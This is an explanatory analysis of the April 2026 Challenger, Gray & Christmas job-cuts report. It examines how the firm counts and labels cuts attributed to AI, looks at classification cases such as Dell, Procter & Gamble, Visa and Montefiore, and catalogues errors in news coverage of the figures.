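# The April 2026 Challenger report: AI as the top cited reason for US job cuts

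## What the Challenger report is and what it counts

US-based employers announced 83,387 job cuts in April 2026 and cited artificial intelligence (AI) as the reason for 21,490 of them, about 26%. The numbers come from the monthly *Challenger Report* (2026), which Challenger, Gray & Christmas published on May 7, 2026. AI was the top cited reason for the second month in a row.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas is an outplacement firm, which employers pay to help the workers they dismiss find new jobs. Each month it adds up announced job cuts, which are positions that employers say they will eliminate. The firm counts a cut when the employer announces it, even if no one has left yet, and records a cited reason based on what the employer said. The 21,490 AI-attributed cuts are announced job cuts for which the recorded reason is AI, whether or not AI was the true cause.

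### The firm and its monthly series

Outplacement is mostly career coaching, résumé help and interview practice, sometimes with psychological support. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *About Us*, James E. Challenger lost his job in 1961, found little help for people in his position, and in 1966 founded the first outplacement firm in the United States. The firm's obituary, *James E. Challenger, Founder of Outplacement* (2019), adds that his employer, a law firm, had dismissed him for taking time off. When he died, the company had 27 offices and more than 300 employees, and helped over 10,000 job seekers a year.

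The obituary dates the layoff report to 1993, but the tables in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July Layoffs Plunge to 33,429, Hiring Plans Tick Up* (2026) start in 1989. The figures for the earliest years look less reliable than the later ones. The 1992 total is probably an estimate, because it is marked with an asterisk and comes to exactly 500,000, with the third and fourth quarters one job apart. From 1989 to 2025, employers announced an average of about 752,000 cuts a year. The highest total was 2.3 million in 2020, during the pandemic.

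The report appeals to markets and reporters partly because it comes out quickly. The April figures appeared a week after the month ended, while the government's monthly survey of layoffs takes about five weeks. The report also has detail that faster official data lack. CME Group (2026), a futures exchange operator, points to its breakdown by industry and state. When a federal shutdown delayed official statistics in the autumn of 2025, Fortune (2025) used the Challenger count as "alternative data" on the job market, alongside figures from the payroll processor ADP and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The report also gives reasons for job cuts. The two official series most often compared with it don't sort layoffs by business cause, so a reporter who wants a monthly number for AI and jobs has few other sources.

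The firm has a commercial interest in that attention because it sells services to companies that are laying people off. Andy Challenger, whom the firm quotes throughout its 2026 releases, is its chief revenue officer. It is less clear what the firm would gain from one cause ranking above another.

### How a cut enters the count

The announcements come from several kinds of sources. CME Group describes the report as a count of corporate layoffs based on data from state labor departments. Those departments receive WARN notices, named after the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. The act generally requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff, usually one that affects at least 50 people at a single site.

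Judging by Challenger's own examples, CME Group's description is too narrow. In July 2026 the firm counted a 7% reduction that the payments company Visa had announced. It also counted 12 nursing positions at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, citing a union press release and an article on the local news site Gothamist. In March it used a company's annual filing. The firm has less information when an employer gives no number. In its March release, it noted that Oracle had reportedly begun layoffs but had not released a total.

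The firm counts all of an employer's announced job cuts in the month of the announcement, even if the cuts will take several years. For multi-year plans and for announcements that give a range, a note under the July tables reads "Challenger records the announced figure." The note does not specify which end of a range the firm uses.

The count also includes voluntary departures. According to a note in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Layoffs Rise 25% to 60,620 in March* (2026), some reductions are workers who will take early retirement or other special offers to leave. The table of reasons lists buyouts separately, with 9,295 cuts in April 2026. A job cut in this series is therefore an eliminated position, and the person who held it may have left willingly and with a payment.

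The firm lists each cut by the location of either the layoff or the corporate headquarters, depending on the announcement, so a large number for one state can include jobs in many others. The releases also refer to cuts by "U.S.-based employers", which leaves open whether the jobs themselves are in the United States.

Finally, the firm does not adjust its numbers for seasonal patterns, though government statisticians do so for most economic series. From 1989 to 2025, employers announced about 18% more cuts in an average first quarter than in an average third quarter. Comparing a month with the same month a year earlier avoids that problem, but a single large event can distort the comparison and make private-sector trends hard to see. In March 2025, for example, government bodies accounted for 216,915 of the 275,240 announced cuts, nearly all of them because of DOGE, the Trump administration's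 drive to shrink the federal government.

### Two hard cases: Dell and Procter & Gamble

Dell Technologies entered the count through its annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which put its workforce at approximately 97,000 people on January 30, 2026. CRN's *Dell Has Reduced Its Workforce By 27 Percent* dates the filing to March 16 and gives the previous year's figure as 108,000, so the workforce had shrunk by about 11,000, or 10%. Challenger, Gray & Christmas included the reduction in its March total and described it as the main part of that month's 18,720 technology cuts.

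This fits the definition of an announced job cut poorly, because the jobs were already gone. The decline occurred over the twelve months to the end of January, and Challenger counted it in March because the filing appeared then. The 11,000 is also a net change in headcount. Dell attributed it to reorganizations, limits on outside hiring and other cost measures, so some of the decline presumably came from people who left voluntarily and were not replaced. FOX 10 Phoenix's *More tech layoffs* lists the split between layoffs and open positions as unknown. Dell booked about $569 million in severance charges for the year, according to CRN, so dismissals or paid departures were part of the decline.

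Challenger, Gray & Christmas did not publish the number of cuts it recorded for Dell or the reason it assigned to them. Only two reasons in the March table, AI (15,341 cuts) and closings (13,931), have totals large enough to include 11,000 cuts at Dell, and Dell described reorganizations, not closings. Unless Challenger split the cuts between several reasons or recorded a much smaller number, Dell probably accounted for most of the AI total in March, the first month of AI's run as the top cited reason. Without those 11,000 cuts, AI would have ranked fifth. The workforce passage in Dell's filing does not name AI as a cause.

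Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, raises the opposite timing problem. On November 19, 2026, it announced that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply (manufacturing and logistics) jobs by 2030. The cuts will include contractors, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026), a Dow Jones story. *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), in the Austrian business magazine trend, reports that the affected units have 52,000 employees in 35 countries. The plan would therefore cut 10,400 to 15,600 jobs, not counting contractors.

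The firm's account of the November figures, by Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, mentions the plan without a job number. Procter & Gamble has its headquarters in Cincinnati, and Ohio's total for November was 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If the firm used the top of the range, 15,600, that leaves 190 cuts for all other employers in the state combined. The bottom of the range would leave 5,390, a lot for a state in which employers had announced only 8,547 cuts in the first seven months of the year. These totals strongly suggest that the firm took the highest figure, which covers the whole world and all the years to 2030, and entered it under Ohio in a single month.

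If so, one plan made up about a fifth of the 75,321 cuts for November. Without it, the total would have been roughly 59,700, well below the 71,321 of November 2025 instead of 6% above it. Many of the jobs are outside the United States, and some may last another four years.

### What the count misses and what it may overstate

The Challenger report is usually compared with two government series. The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) is a monthly Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers. Its estimate of layoffs and discharges covers people whose employers ended their jobs during the month, including those fired for poor work and those let go when seasonal work finished. Initial claims are new applications for unemployment benefits, which the Labor Department totals every week from state records.

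| Measure | What it counts | When a job loss appears |
|---|---|---|
| Announced job cuts (Challenger) | Positions that employers say they will eliminate | In the month of the announcement |
| WARN notices | Workers whom a larger employer warns of a mass layoff or closing | Usually about 60 days before the job ends |
| JOLTS layoffs | Layoffs and discharges that happened, estimated from a survey | In the month the job ends |
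| Initial claims | New applications for unemployment benefits | In the week a person applies |

Suppose a manufacturer announces in June that it will close a plant with 500 workers in August. The Challenger count rises by 500 in June, and the company files a WARN notice with the state at about the same time. JOLTS counts the layoffs in August. Initial claims may rise in late August and September, probably by fewer than 500, because some workers will have found other jobs and others will not apply. If the company finds a buyer in July and the workers keep their jobs, the 500 cuts remain in the Challenger total for June but never appear in JOLTS or claims.

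The Challenger report counts job cuts that employers announce they plan to make, whereas weekly jobless claims are filed by people who are already out of work. A cook who loses a job at a small restaurant can file a claim but won't appear in the Challenger count, because nobody announces the dismissal. CME Group calls the report "basically a rehash" of weekly claims, which understates the difference.

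The count mainly misses job losses that never become public. CME Group notes that it leaves out jobs that employers eliminate in small batches over a longer period. But small cuts can be counted if they are publicized, and Challenger included 12 positions at Montefiore after a union had publicized them. An employer that quietly shrinks by attrition, leaving posts empty when people leave, adds nothing to the total. If it announces that it will do this, or that it will cancel unfilled vacancies, those positions can enter the count, and the total does not separate them from actual dismissals.

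Announced cuts that never happen, by contrast, inflate the count. Companies may change their plans when business improves, more people resign than expected, or a new chief executive has other ideas. The firm does not appear to subtract these cuts later, since its July release gave exactly the same totals for January through April 2026 as its earlier releases. That is reasonable for a record of announcements, but it means that adding up the monthly totals does not give the number of people who lost their jobs.

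### The AI category from 2023 to 2025

The firm adds new reasons to its list in response to events. The July 2026 table has 25, including tariffs, the expiry of a tax credit for electric vehicles, and avian flu (87 cuts). The firm added AI in 2023, so the series cannot show whether employers were blaming AI before then. Any such cuts would be counted under another reason.

The number of AI-attributed cuts was small at first. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) counts 71,825 from 2023 to 2025, of which 54,836 were in 2025. The total for 2023 and 2024 together was 16,989, less than a third of the 2025 figure.

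The rise in 2025 was uneven. Fortune reported 31,039 AI-attributed cuts in October alone, more than half of the year's total. November and December together added only 6,422. Monthly totals that vary this much depend heavily on which cuts a few large employers announce and how they explain them.

AI's share of all cuts announced in 2025 was 5%. The year's total of 1,206,374 was unusually high because it included 293,753 cuts that the firm attributed directly to DOGE. Without them, AI's share would have been about 6%, so the federal layoffs explain little of the rise to 26% in April 2026.

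The firm's March 2026 release lists 107,094 AI-attributed cuts since 2023, but adding the first three months of 2026 to the total at the end of 2025 gives 99,470. The March figure is most likely a mistake, because the July release agrees exactly with the December one. By the end of April, employers had cited AI for 49,135 cuts in 2026, about nine-tenths of the total for all of 2025.

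## The April 2026 figures and how the news reported them

US employers announced 38% more job cuts in April 2026 than in March (60,620) and 21% fewer than in April 2025 (105,441). AI was the top cited reason in April but only the third for the year to date.

| | April 2026 | Share of April's cuts | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All announced job cuts | 83,387 | 100% | 300,749 |
| AI | 21,490 | 26% | 49,135 |
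| Closings | 14,782 | 18% | 52,187 |
| Cost-cutting | 12,912 | 15% | 28,894 |
| Voluntary severance or buyouts | 9,295 | 11% | 9,656 |
| Market and economic conditions | 7,955 | 10% | 53,058 |
| Restructuring | 4,391 | 5% | 42,307 |
| Contract loss | 2,667 | 3% | 34,484 |
| All other reasons | 9,895 | 12% | 31,028 |
| Hiring plans | 10,049 | | 60,936 |

In its April release, Challenger, Gray & Christmas gave monthly figures for only the four largest reasons. The other entries come from subtracting the year-to-date totals in the firm's *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026) from those in the April release.

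Employers gave other reasons, or none, for 61,897 of April's cuts. AI's first place depends partly on how finely Challenger divides the reasons for cuts. A company short of money could attribute its layoffs to cost-cutting, restructuring or market conditions, which Challenger lists separately. Those three categories together account for 25,258 cuts in April, more than AI.

AI accounts for only part of the rise from March. AI-attributed cuts grew by 6,149, or 40%, about as fast as total cuts, so AI's share barely moved (from 25.3% to 25.8%). Buyouts grew by more, from 361 to 9,295. Technology companies and government bodies together announced 22,663 more cuts than in March, nearly all of the total increase of 22,767.

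Hiring plans fell 69% from March and 38% from April 2025. The drop from March is partly seasonal, because summer jobs made up about a fifth of March's plans. Hiring announcements also vary widely from month to month, and the April figure was slightly above the 9,802 of April 2024. Over the first four months, hiring plans were down 13% from the same period of 2025 because entertainment and leisure companies announced only 8,261 hires, compared with 28,000 a year earlier. Plans in all other industries combined rose by about 25%.

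### First for the month, third for the year

The year-to-date ranking includes January and February, when employers rarely cited AI. Of the 156,742 cuts they announced in those two months, they attributed 12,304 (8%) to AI, 38,506 to market and economic conditions, and 31,416 to contract loss.

A few large layoff plans can determine how the cited reasons rank for months. CBS News' *Layoffs jumped in January as companies pull back on hiring* (2026) reported that the delivery company UPS planned to cut 30,000 jobs that year and that Amazon was cutting 16,000. The UPS plan probably makes up most of the contract-loss figure, since transportation companies announced 31,243 cuts in January and fewer than 1,000 in the next two months combined.

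In March and April, employers cited AI for 36,831 job cuts and market conditions for 14,552. In the year-to-date totals, AI trailed market conditions by 26,202 cuts at the end of February and by 3,923 at the end of April, when it also trailed closings by 3,052. AI's share of the year's cuts rose from 13% at the end of March to 16% at the end of April.

The monthly and cumulative rankings are easy to mix up. Axios' *AI becomes the easy alibi for waves of layoffs* (2026), published the day before the April release, described AI as the largest cited reason for US layoffs "through Q1". AI had led in March alone, but it ranked fifth for the first quarter as a whole, with 27,645 cuts.

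### The comparison with 2025

Employers announced half as many job cuts in the first four months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. Most of the drop comes from the federal layoffs under DOGE in early 2025, as the totals with and without government employers show.

| Announced job cuts | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employers, January to April | 602,493 | 300,749 | −50% |
| Government | 282,227 | 11,419 | −96% |
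| All except government | 320,266 | 289,330 | −10% |
| All except government, January to March | 217,607 | 215,092 | −1% |
| All except government, April | 102,659 | 74,238 | −28% |

CME Group published both years' totals without government job cuts and concluded that the underlying pace was similar. This comparison is a better guide to what companies were doing than the 50% fall, but it is imperfect because the 2025 total still includes any cuts that contractors and nonprofits made after losing federal money.

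Almost all of the 10% fall came in April. Through March, employers outside government had announced nearly the same number of cuts in 2026 as in 2025. April 2025 was an unusually heavy month. Warehousing companies alone announced 22,050 cuts that month, according to CME Group (2025), compared with 5,743 in April 2026. The decline is therefore weak evidence that layoffs eased generally in 2026.

The federal layoffs cannot explain the 21% fall between the two Aprils either. investingLive (2026), a market news site, wrote on the morning of the release that the fall owed much to DOGE. But the big federal cuts had come in February and March 2025. Government bodies announced 2,782 cuts that April, fewer than the 9,149 they announced in April 2026.

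The press reported both versions of the comparison. Fast Company's *Layoffs are actually on the decline in 2026* (2026) opened with the 50% fall. The Wall Street Journal put the fall at 10%, according to *AI isn’t crushing the labor market* (2026), a summary of the Journal's story in Business Report, a Baton Rouge business magazine. The summary doesn't mention that the 10% figure leaves out government, so it gives readers no way to reconcile that figure with Challenger's headline 50%.

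### How outlets described AI's role

Several outlets wrote, within a few lines, both that employers cited AI as a reason for the cuts and that AI caused them. In *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026), CBS News called AI a "top cause" in the headline, described it in the first sentence as the leading reason companies cite, and called it the "top driver" of layoffs in the second.

Some of this looseness began with the firm. In its April release, it called AI "the third-leading cause of layoff plans" for the year, and The Independent's *Companies blame AI for deep job cuts* (2026) used nearly the same phrase. But the article attributes the explanation to the companies, both through the word "blame" in its headline and in its opening, which says companies had named AI as the "leading driver" of job cuts.

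HR Dive (2026), a trade publication for personnel managers, first used the careful phrase "leading reason cited" but a paragraph later wrote of "AI-driven cuts". The technology site eWeek went furthest. Its article *Tech Companies Cut 33,000 Jobs in April Amid AI Spending Push* (2026) first said that companies cited AI, then discussed AI under a heading about the "chief culprits" and called it the "primary reason" for recent layoffs.

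Bloomberg had used looser language about the March figures. Its article *US Job-Cut Announcements in Tech Keep Rising With AI Adoption* (2026) linked the cuts to AI in the headline and described AI investment as a catalyst for leaner staffing. That goes beyond reporting a cited reason but is vaguer than calling AI the cause.

The outlets also differed in how much they added to the press release. Nearly all repeated Andy Challenger's remark that money for the eliminated roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was doing the work. HR Dive added the most company statements, quoting executives of Snap, Microsoft and Meta from a blog post and earnings calls. The local Fox stations added almost nothing. FOX 10 Phoenix's *April job cuts up nearly 40%* (2026) mainly lists industries and reasons, and FOX LA's *April job cuts up nearly 40%* (2026) and FOX 35 Orlando's *April job cuts up nearly 40%*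 (2026) are copies of the same story.

| Outlet | Leads with | Words for AI's role | Outside voices and caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | AI's share of cuts | "top cause", "top driver" | Economist Ed Yardeni; unnamed skeptics |
| The Independent | AI in first place again | "blame", "leading driver" | Economist Diane Swonk, on hiring in health care |
| Business Report, on the Wall Street Journal's story | Fewer layoffs outside technology | "tied, at least in part" | None |
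| HR Dive | Technology cuts | "leading reason cited", "AI-driven" | David Stout, head of the AI startup webAI |
| eWeek | Technology cuts | "primary reason", "chief culprits" | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI |
| FOX 10 Phoenix | Rise from March | "factor driving" cuts, "in part" | None |

The caveats were mostly short and came late. CBS News gave one sentence to skeptics who doubt that AI is the sole cause, then cited Yardeni for official figures that might support a link between AI and layoffs. In its last paragraph, eWeek reported Altman's view that companies use AI as cover for other reasons. HR Dive also ended with its skeptic, Stout, who argued that companies with enormous infrastructure costs benefit from talk of replacing workers. The Independent cited an economist and the official April jobs report only to describe the wider labor market, and raised no doubts about the AI label.

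### The wrong total of 88,387

CBS News gave the April total as 88,387 job cuts and AI's share as 26%. These numbers are inconsistent, since the 21,490 cuts attributed to AI are 24.3% of 88,387 but 25.8% of 83,387. CBS also reported a 38% rise from March, which fits a total of 83,387, while 88,387 would have been a 46% rise.

The evidence suggests that Challenger did not first publish 88,387 and correct it later. YCharts' *US Challenger Job Cuts* (2026), a page from a financial data service, recorded 83,387 at 7:58 on the morning of the release. A month later, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) still listed 83,387 for April. April's cuts for each reason can also be calculated from the firm's tables by subtracting the March year-to-date figure and the May cuts from the May year-to-date figure, and they add up to exactly 83,387.

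The origin of the wrong figure is unknown. The earliest known use is in a CBS News story, which included it by May 8, and CBS had not corrected it by mid-June. The most likely explanation is a typing error at CBS, because the two totals differ by a single digit.

Other sites repeated the incorrect April total of 88,387. JBizNews' *Artificial Intelligence Named Top Driver of U.S. Job Cuts* (2026) printed it on May 8, along with Yardeni's figures and a surge in the share price of the shoe company Allbirds, both of which were in the CBS story. It probably took all three from CBS. It also gave the correct year-to-date total of 300,749, which the monthly figures add up to only if April's is 83,387. Another JBizNews article, *US Job Cuts Rise 38% In April* (2026), gave the correct April figure.

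Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Tops U.S. Layoff Causes for Second Consecutive Month* (2026) calculated a share of 24.3%, which didn't match the reported percentage, and suggested that Challenger might be leaving some categories out of the denominator. It advised readers to rely on the absolute figures instead of the percentage. The percentage was correct, but one of those figures, the total, contained a typing error.

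### Other errors in the coverage

FOX 10 Phoenix and FOX LA both reported, in identical wording, that roughly 26% of companies had cited AI as the reason for their layoffs. The 26% is a share of job cuts, not companies. Suppose ten companies announce 1,000 cuts in total and one of them cites AI for 260. AI then accounts for 26% of the cuts, although only 10% of the companies cited it. Challenger's April release does not give the number of employers that cited AI, so nobody can calculate the share of companies from it. The Independent made a milder version of this mistake when it called AI the "most frequently cited" reason. Challenger ranks reasons by the number of job cuts, so a single very large employer can put a reason first.

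The trade publication Food Logistics headlined its article *Supply Chain Companies Cite AI as Main Reason for Job Cuts* (2026). The headline could be true, but the article doesn't support it, because its figures, though accurate, cover employers in every industry. Warehousing and transportation companies together announced 6,981 cuts in April, and the release does not break those down by reason.

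HR Dive and FOX 10 Phoenix both reported that chemical companies had announced 4,975 cuts in April, but that was the total since January. The April figure was 101. The mistake was easy to make because the release gave 4,975 without specifying the period and mentioned "through April" only for the 2025 comparison. The error affected HR Dive's argument, which used the chemical industry, where AI was the main cited reason for cuts this year, to show that AI's impact extended beyond technology. Chemical companies had announced 4,701 of the cuts in January, when CBS News reported layoffs at the chemical manufacturer Dow that the company attributed partly to AI. The January cuts are evidence of AI-attributed cuts outside technology early in the year, but not that such cuts were spreading in April.

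The firm's wording also misled readers about how unusual the month was. The firm called the April total the "third highest since 2009" and listed only earlier Aprils for comparison, so it evidently meant the third-highest April. FOX 10 Phoenix repeated the phrase without that context, and JBizNews reported the total as the third highest for any month. But seven of the previous fifteen months had higher totals, including January 2026 with 108,435.

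CBS News also applied a comment about one industry to layoffs in general. It wrote that, according to Challenger, President Trump's tariffs and the war in Iran were among the other factors driving layoffs. In the release, Andy Challenger named tariffs and the war when discussing manufacturers of industrial goods. Employers across all industries cited tariffs for just 37 of April's cuts. Tariffs could have had a larger indirect effect, since a company hurt by them might cite market conditions instead, but the recorded reasons do not show one.

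CME Group reported that hiring rose 2.5% from April 2025, but the figures it printed show a 38% decrease, from 16,191 to 10,049. eWeek inferred from the hiring figures that companies were laying people off to rehire for different roles. Challenger's totals cannot show this because they do not match the companies hiring with those cutting, or the old jobs with the new ones.

eWeek also treated announcements as completed dismissals. It described the 49,135 AI-attributed cuts since January as "termination letters", and the 9,295 buyouts as employees who had accepted an offer to leave. Business Report similarly wrote that more than 85,000 technology workers had already lost their jobs in 2026. Some of those workers were probably still in their jobs when the stories appeared.

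## How a job cut comes to be labelled as due to AI

Employers explain layoffs in their own words, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas assigns each explanation to one of about two dozen standard reasons. The firm does not publish the reason it chose for each employer, but its monthly totals and comments show how it classified some of the largest announcements.

January 2026 offers three examples. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026) reports that 30,000 cuts at UPS followed its break with Amazon. These must be under contract loss, the only reason with a large enough total (30,784). Amazon's 16,000 cuts, which the firm described as a restructuring of management layers, almost certainly went under restructuring (20,044). Dow cited a shift to AI and automation, and most of its cuts must be under AI, because in April Challenger, Gray &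 Christmas named AI as the main reason cited for the chemical industry's cuts in 2026, most of which Dow had announced.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said that AI would cost jobs in the coming years, but Andy Challenger judged that excess hiring and surplus management layers explained the company's January cut better than AI did. Challenger's comment shows that an executive's general statements about AI are not enough for the AI label, and that the firm sometimes weighs causes itself instead of only recording what an employer said.

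### One reason for each cut

The job cuts listed under each reason in Challenger, Gray & Christmas's table add up exactly to the monthly total. In March 2026, for example, the cuts under 17 reasons added up to 60,620. The firm therefore counts each cut once, even when the employer gave several reasons. It could divide a large announcement between two reasons, but it has not described doing so.

Many announcements give more than one reason for job cuts. CBS News reported that Dow and the social media company Pinterest attributed their January layoffs to AI only "in part", but the report's table has no category for partial reasons. Suppose a company cuts 1,000 jobs because its sales are falling and because AI tools let fewer people do the work. Unless the cuts are divided between the two reasons, the AI total rises by either 1,000 or zero.

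The firm lists the reasons in its tables without grouping them. Sorting the larger ones from 2025 by type makes the overlaps easier to see.

| Type of reason | Reasons in the table, with cuts in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Pressure on the business | Market and economic conditions (253,206), bankruptcy (38,883), contract loss (16,797), demand downturn (9,802) |
| Management decisions | Closing (191,480), restructuring (133,611), cost-cutting (81,392), acquisition or merger (25,622) |
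| Technology | Artificial intelligence (54,836), "Technological Update (possibly AI)" (20,219) |
| Government action | DOGE actions (293,753), indirect effects of DOGE (20,976), federal cuts and shutdown (9,058), tariffs (7,908) |
| How the jobs end | Voluntary severance or buyouts (1,295) |
| Unknown | No reason provided (21,918) |

These types of reason can overlap. A company whose sales have fallen may close an office and offer the staff there buyouts, which fits three reasons at once. AI can also be part of the reason for a closing, a restructuring or a round of buyouts. The firm has not published a rule for choosing between reasons when several apply.

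Challenger, Gray & Christmas assigns a reason to nearly every job cut it counts. The tables it published in June imply that only 860 of April's cuts, or 1%, had no reason. Company statements about layoffs are often vague, so some of the reasons assigned to the other 99% are probably based on weak evidence.

### AI and the reasons closest to it

Restructuring and cost-cutting are the hardest reasons to separate from AI, because a company that adopts AI usually reorganizes and hopes to save money. In March, the firm noted that Meta was laying off workers in its Reality Labs division as it turned toward AI. Those cuts could count as restructuring or as AI, and the firm did not say which it chose. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June Layoffs Cool to 45,849, Down 53% from May* (2026), Andy Challenger combines the categories, describing technology companies as restructuring around AI, automating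 roles and moving budgets toward new capabilities.

Two other reasons for job cuts begin with "Technological Update". Challenger, Gray & Christmas explained in July 2026 that it uses one of them, "Technological Update (possibly AI)", when a company says new technology was the main reason for layoffs and alludes to AI without tying it directly to the cuts. A cut labelled as due to AI should therefore be one that the employer itself linked directly to AI.

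The other category, "Technological Update (automation)", first had an entry in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Layoffs Plunge 55% to 48,307 in February; Hiring Plans Down 56% YTD* (2026), with 1,353 cuts. The firm added none from March through July. The name suggests machinery or ordinary software, but the firm has not said how it distinguishes automation from AI. Dow named both automation and AI, and the firm evidently counted its cuts under AI.

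The same question applies to Procter & Gamble's plan to cut product-supply jobs by 2030, which Challenger, Gray & Christmas probably recorded as 15,600 cuts in November. The firm explained that month's increase by pointing to companies "reorganizing around automation and AI". Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), a reprint of a story from The Hill, quotes Andy Challenger saying that consumer products makers and insurers were among the companies citing AI. Procter & Gamble announced most of the consumer products cuts that month, so its plan is probably in the AI total. If that total includes all 15,600 cuts, moving them to automation would lower AI's share of November's cuts from 28% to about 7%.

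The "possibly AI" label has almost disappeared. It covered 20,219 cuts in 2025, more than a third as many as the "AI" label, but only 12 in the first seven months of 2026. Employers may have become more direct. Andy Challenger said in July that their messaging had "swung from hedging to aggressively citing" AI. Challenger's firm may also have started to apply the "AI" label more readily. The published tables don't distinguish between these explanations.

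Comparisons of AI-attributed cuts in 2025 and 2026 probably overstate the growth. The AI total for January through April 2026 equals 90% of the AI total for all of 2025, but only 65% of that year's 75,055 cuts under AI and "possibly AI" combined. Most of the growth remains after counting the "possibly AI" cuts, because the 2026 total covers only four months.

### Visa and Montefiore

In its July 2026 release, the firm acknowledged ambiguity in what counts as an AI-attributed cut and described two decisions from that month.

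Challenger presented Visa as the straightforward case. Visa linked its 7% reduction to a drive for efficiency, with AI changing how the work would be done, and Challenger recorded the cuts as due to AI. It could also have classed them as cost-cutting or restructuring. Visa's explanation was also about the future. Cuts can be labelled as due to AI when an employer makes them because it expects AI to do the work later.

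The 12 nursing jobs that Montefiore cut were in utilization review, which involves checking whether a patient's treatment is necessary and whether insurance should cover it. The hospital system had adopted software from Datavant, a health-data company. The nurses' union, the New York State Nurses Association, filed a class-action grievance (a formal complaint on behalf of a group of workers) and said in a press release that the hospital was replacing people with AI software. If so, the union's new contract would require the hospital to meet with union leaders. In the Gothamist article, hospital leaders called the union's description "misleading".

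Datavant promotes its software's AI features on its website, but the hospital had not made clear which Datavant product it was using, so the firm recorded the 12 cuts as "possibly AI". The case does not fit the firm's rule very well. The rule assumes that the company blames new technology and hints at AI, but at Montefiore the union brought up AI and the hospital objected.

The two decisions show how much the label depends on what the employer says. At Montefiore, 12 people lost their positions after the arrival of a particular piece of software related to their work. That is more specific evidence of job replacement than Visa's statement about reshaping work, yet Challenger counts only Visa's cuts as due to AI. Its approach is defensible, because a union can have its own reasons for blaming AI and Challenger had no way to inspect the software. But the approach also lets an employer keep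 its cuts out of the AI total by saying little about the technology it uses.

Montefiore's cuts were too few to affect any ranking. They were the only "possibly AI" cuts from January through July. Fox Business' *July layoffs drop to lowest level in 2 years, Challenger says* (2026) reported that the firm tracks such announcements separately, but omitted this detail. Across health care, the firm had by then recorded only one AI-attributed announcement, 39 cuts at a California telehealth provider in October 2025.

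### What the AI label establishes

An AI label means that Challenger understood the employer to have connected the cuts to AI. The labels are useful for showing how companies explain layoffs, and they come from public statements that others can often check.

A job cut labelled as due to AI may have had another cause. Announcements seldom contain enough information to judge whether the employer would have kept the positions without AI. A company might have cut the same number of people because of weak sales and mentioned AI as well. Employers may also prefer one explanation to another, for example because of how investors will react. In January, Andy Challenger said it was "difficult to say how big an impact AI is having on layoffs specifically".

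The label also covers cuts made for different reasons, which all count toward the same total. Software may already do the work, or the employer may expect it to later. The employer may also want to spend the salary money on AI, which Andy Challenger described as common among technology companies in April.

The table can also understate AI's influence. In the firm's May release, Andy Challenger linked a rise in cuts from mergers and bankruptcies to companies repositioning "for an AI-driven economy", but the AI total doesn't include those cuts. The firm had a separate category for DOGE's indirect effects, which covered private employers and nonprofits that lost federal funding, but it has none for AI's. If a company lays people off after losing customers to a competitor's AI product, the firm will probably record the cause as a demand downturn or a financial loss.

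### How classification affects first place

AI's lead over closings, the second-largest reason, was 1,410 cuts in March (15,341 against 13,931) and 6,708 in April (21,490 against 14,782).

AI's lead in March was small enough that a single classification decision could have reversed it. Closings would have ranked first if Challenger had recorded 706 of the AI-attributed cuts as closings, or 1,411 of them under a smaller category such as cost-cutting. Dell's reduction of about 11,000 positions, which probably makes up most of the AI total for March, is several times larger than either number.

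April's result was more secure. Closings would have ranked first only if at least 3,355 cuts had been moved from AI to closings, or 6,709 from AI to a smaller category such as restructuring. A single announcement could still be that large, since UPS, Amazon and Dell each accounted for more than 10,000 cuts earlier in the year. But the firm has not published April's AI-attributed cuts by employer, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies' cuts would have to be reclassified to change the ranking.

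Merging related reasons can also change the ranking. Restructuring and cost-cutting are the most natural pair to merge, because both describe a decision to run the company with fewer people or less money.

| Reason or combination of reasons | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 15,341 | 21,490 |
| Closings | 13,931 | 14,782 |
| Restructuring and cost-cutting | 15,240 | 17,303 |
| Restructuring, cost-cutting and consolidation | 15,536 | 17,579 |
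| Restructuring, cost-cutting and buyouts | 15,601 | 26,598 |
| Restructuring, cost-cutting and market conditions | 21,837 | 25,258 |

In March, AI was cited for only 101 more job cuts than restructuring and cost-cutting combined. Adding the 296 cuts under consolidation, another kind of reorganization, puts the combined total above AI's. In April, AI led by more than 3,900 cuts with or without consolidation in the total. It fell behind only when the total also included buyouts or market conditions.

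These combinations do not make the firm's ranking wrong, because a broad enough group will outrank any single reason, and market conditions differ enough from cost-cutting to deserve their own category. Combining AI with the two "Technological Update" categories would have changed nothing in March or April, when neither had any cuts. AI was the top cited reason on the firm's list, but for March in particular, small changes to that list could have put another reason first.

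Labelling some cuts differently would have raised AI's share or rank. Buyouts are a way of ending jobs, and an employer may offer them for any reason, including to free money for AI. If Challenger had counted all 9,295 of April's buyouts as AI cuts, AI's share of the month's total would have been 37% instead of 26%. If it had recorded Amazon's 16,000 January layoffs as AI cuts, the AI total for January through April would have been 65,135, and AI would have ranked first for that period instead of third.

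### The January cuts that the firm counted twice

The March release gave a running total of 107,094 AI-attributed cuts since 2023. This was too high by 7,624, the number of AI-attributed cuts in January.

The error began in the February release. The running total was 71,825 at the end of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, and the January release correctly added 7,624 to reach 79,449. In February, instead of adding that month's 4,680 cuts, the firm evidently added the year-to-date figure of 12,304, which already included January. In March it correctly added that month's 15,341 cuts, but to the wrong total.

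| Release | Published total since 2023 | Total without the double count |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 71,825 | 71,825 |
| January 2026 | 79,449 | 79,449 |
| February 2026 | 91,753 | 84,129 |
| March 2026 (PDF) | 107,094 | 99,470 |
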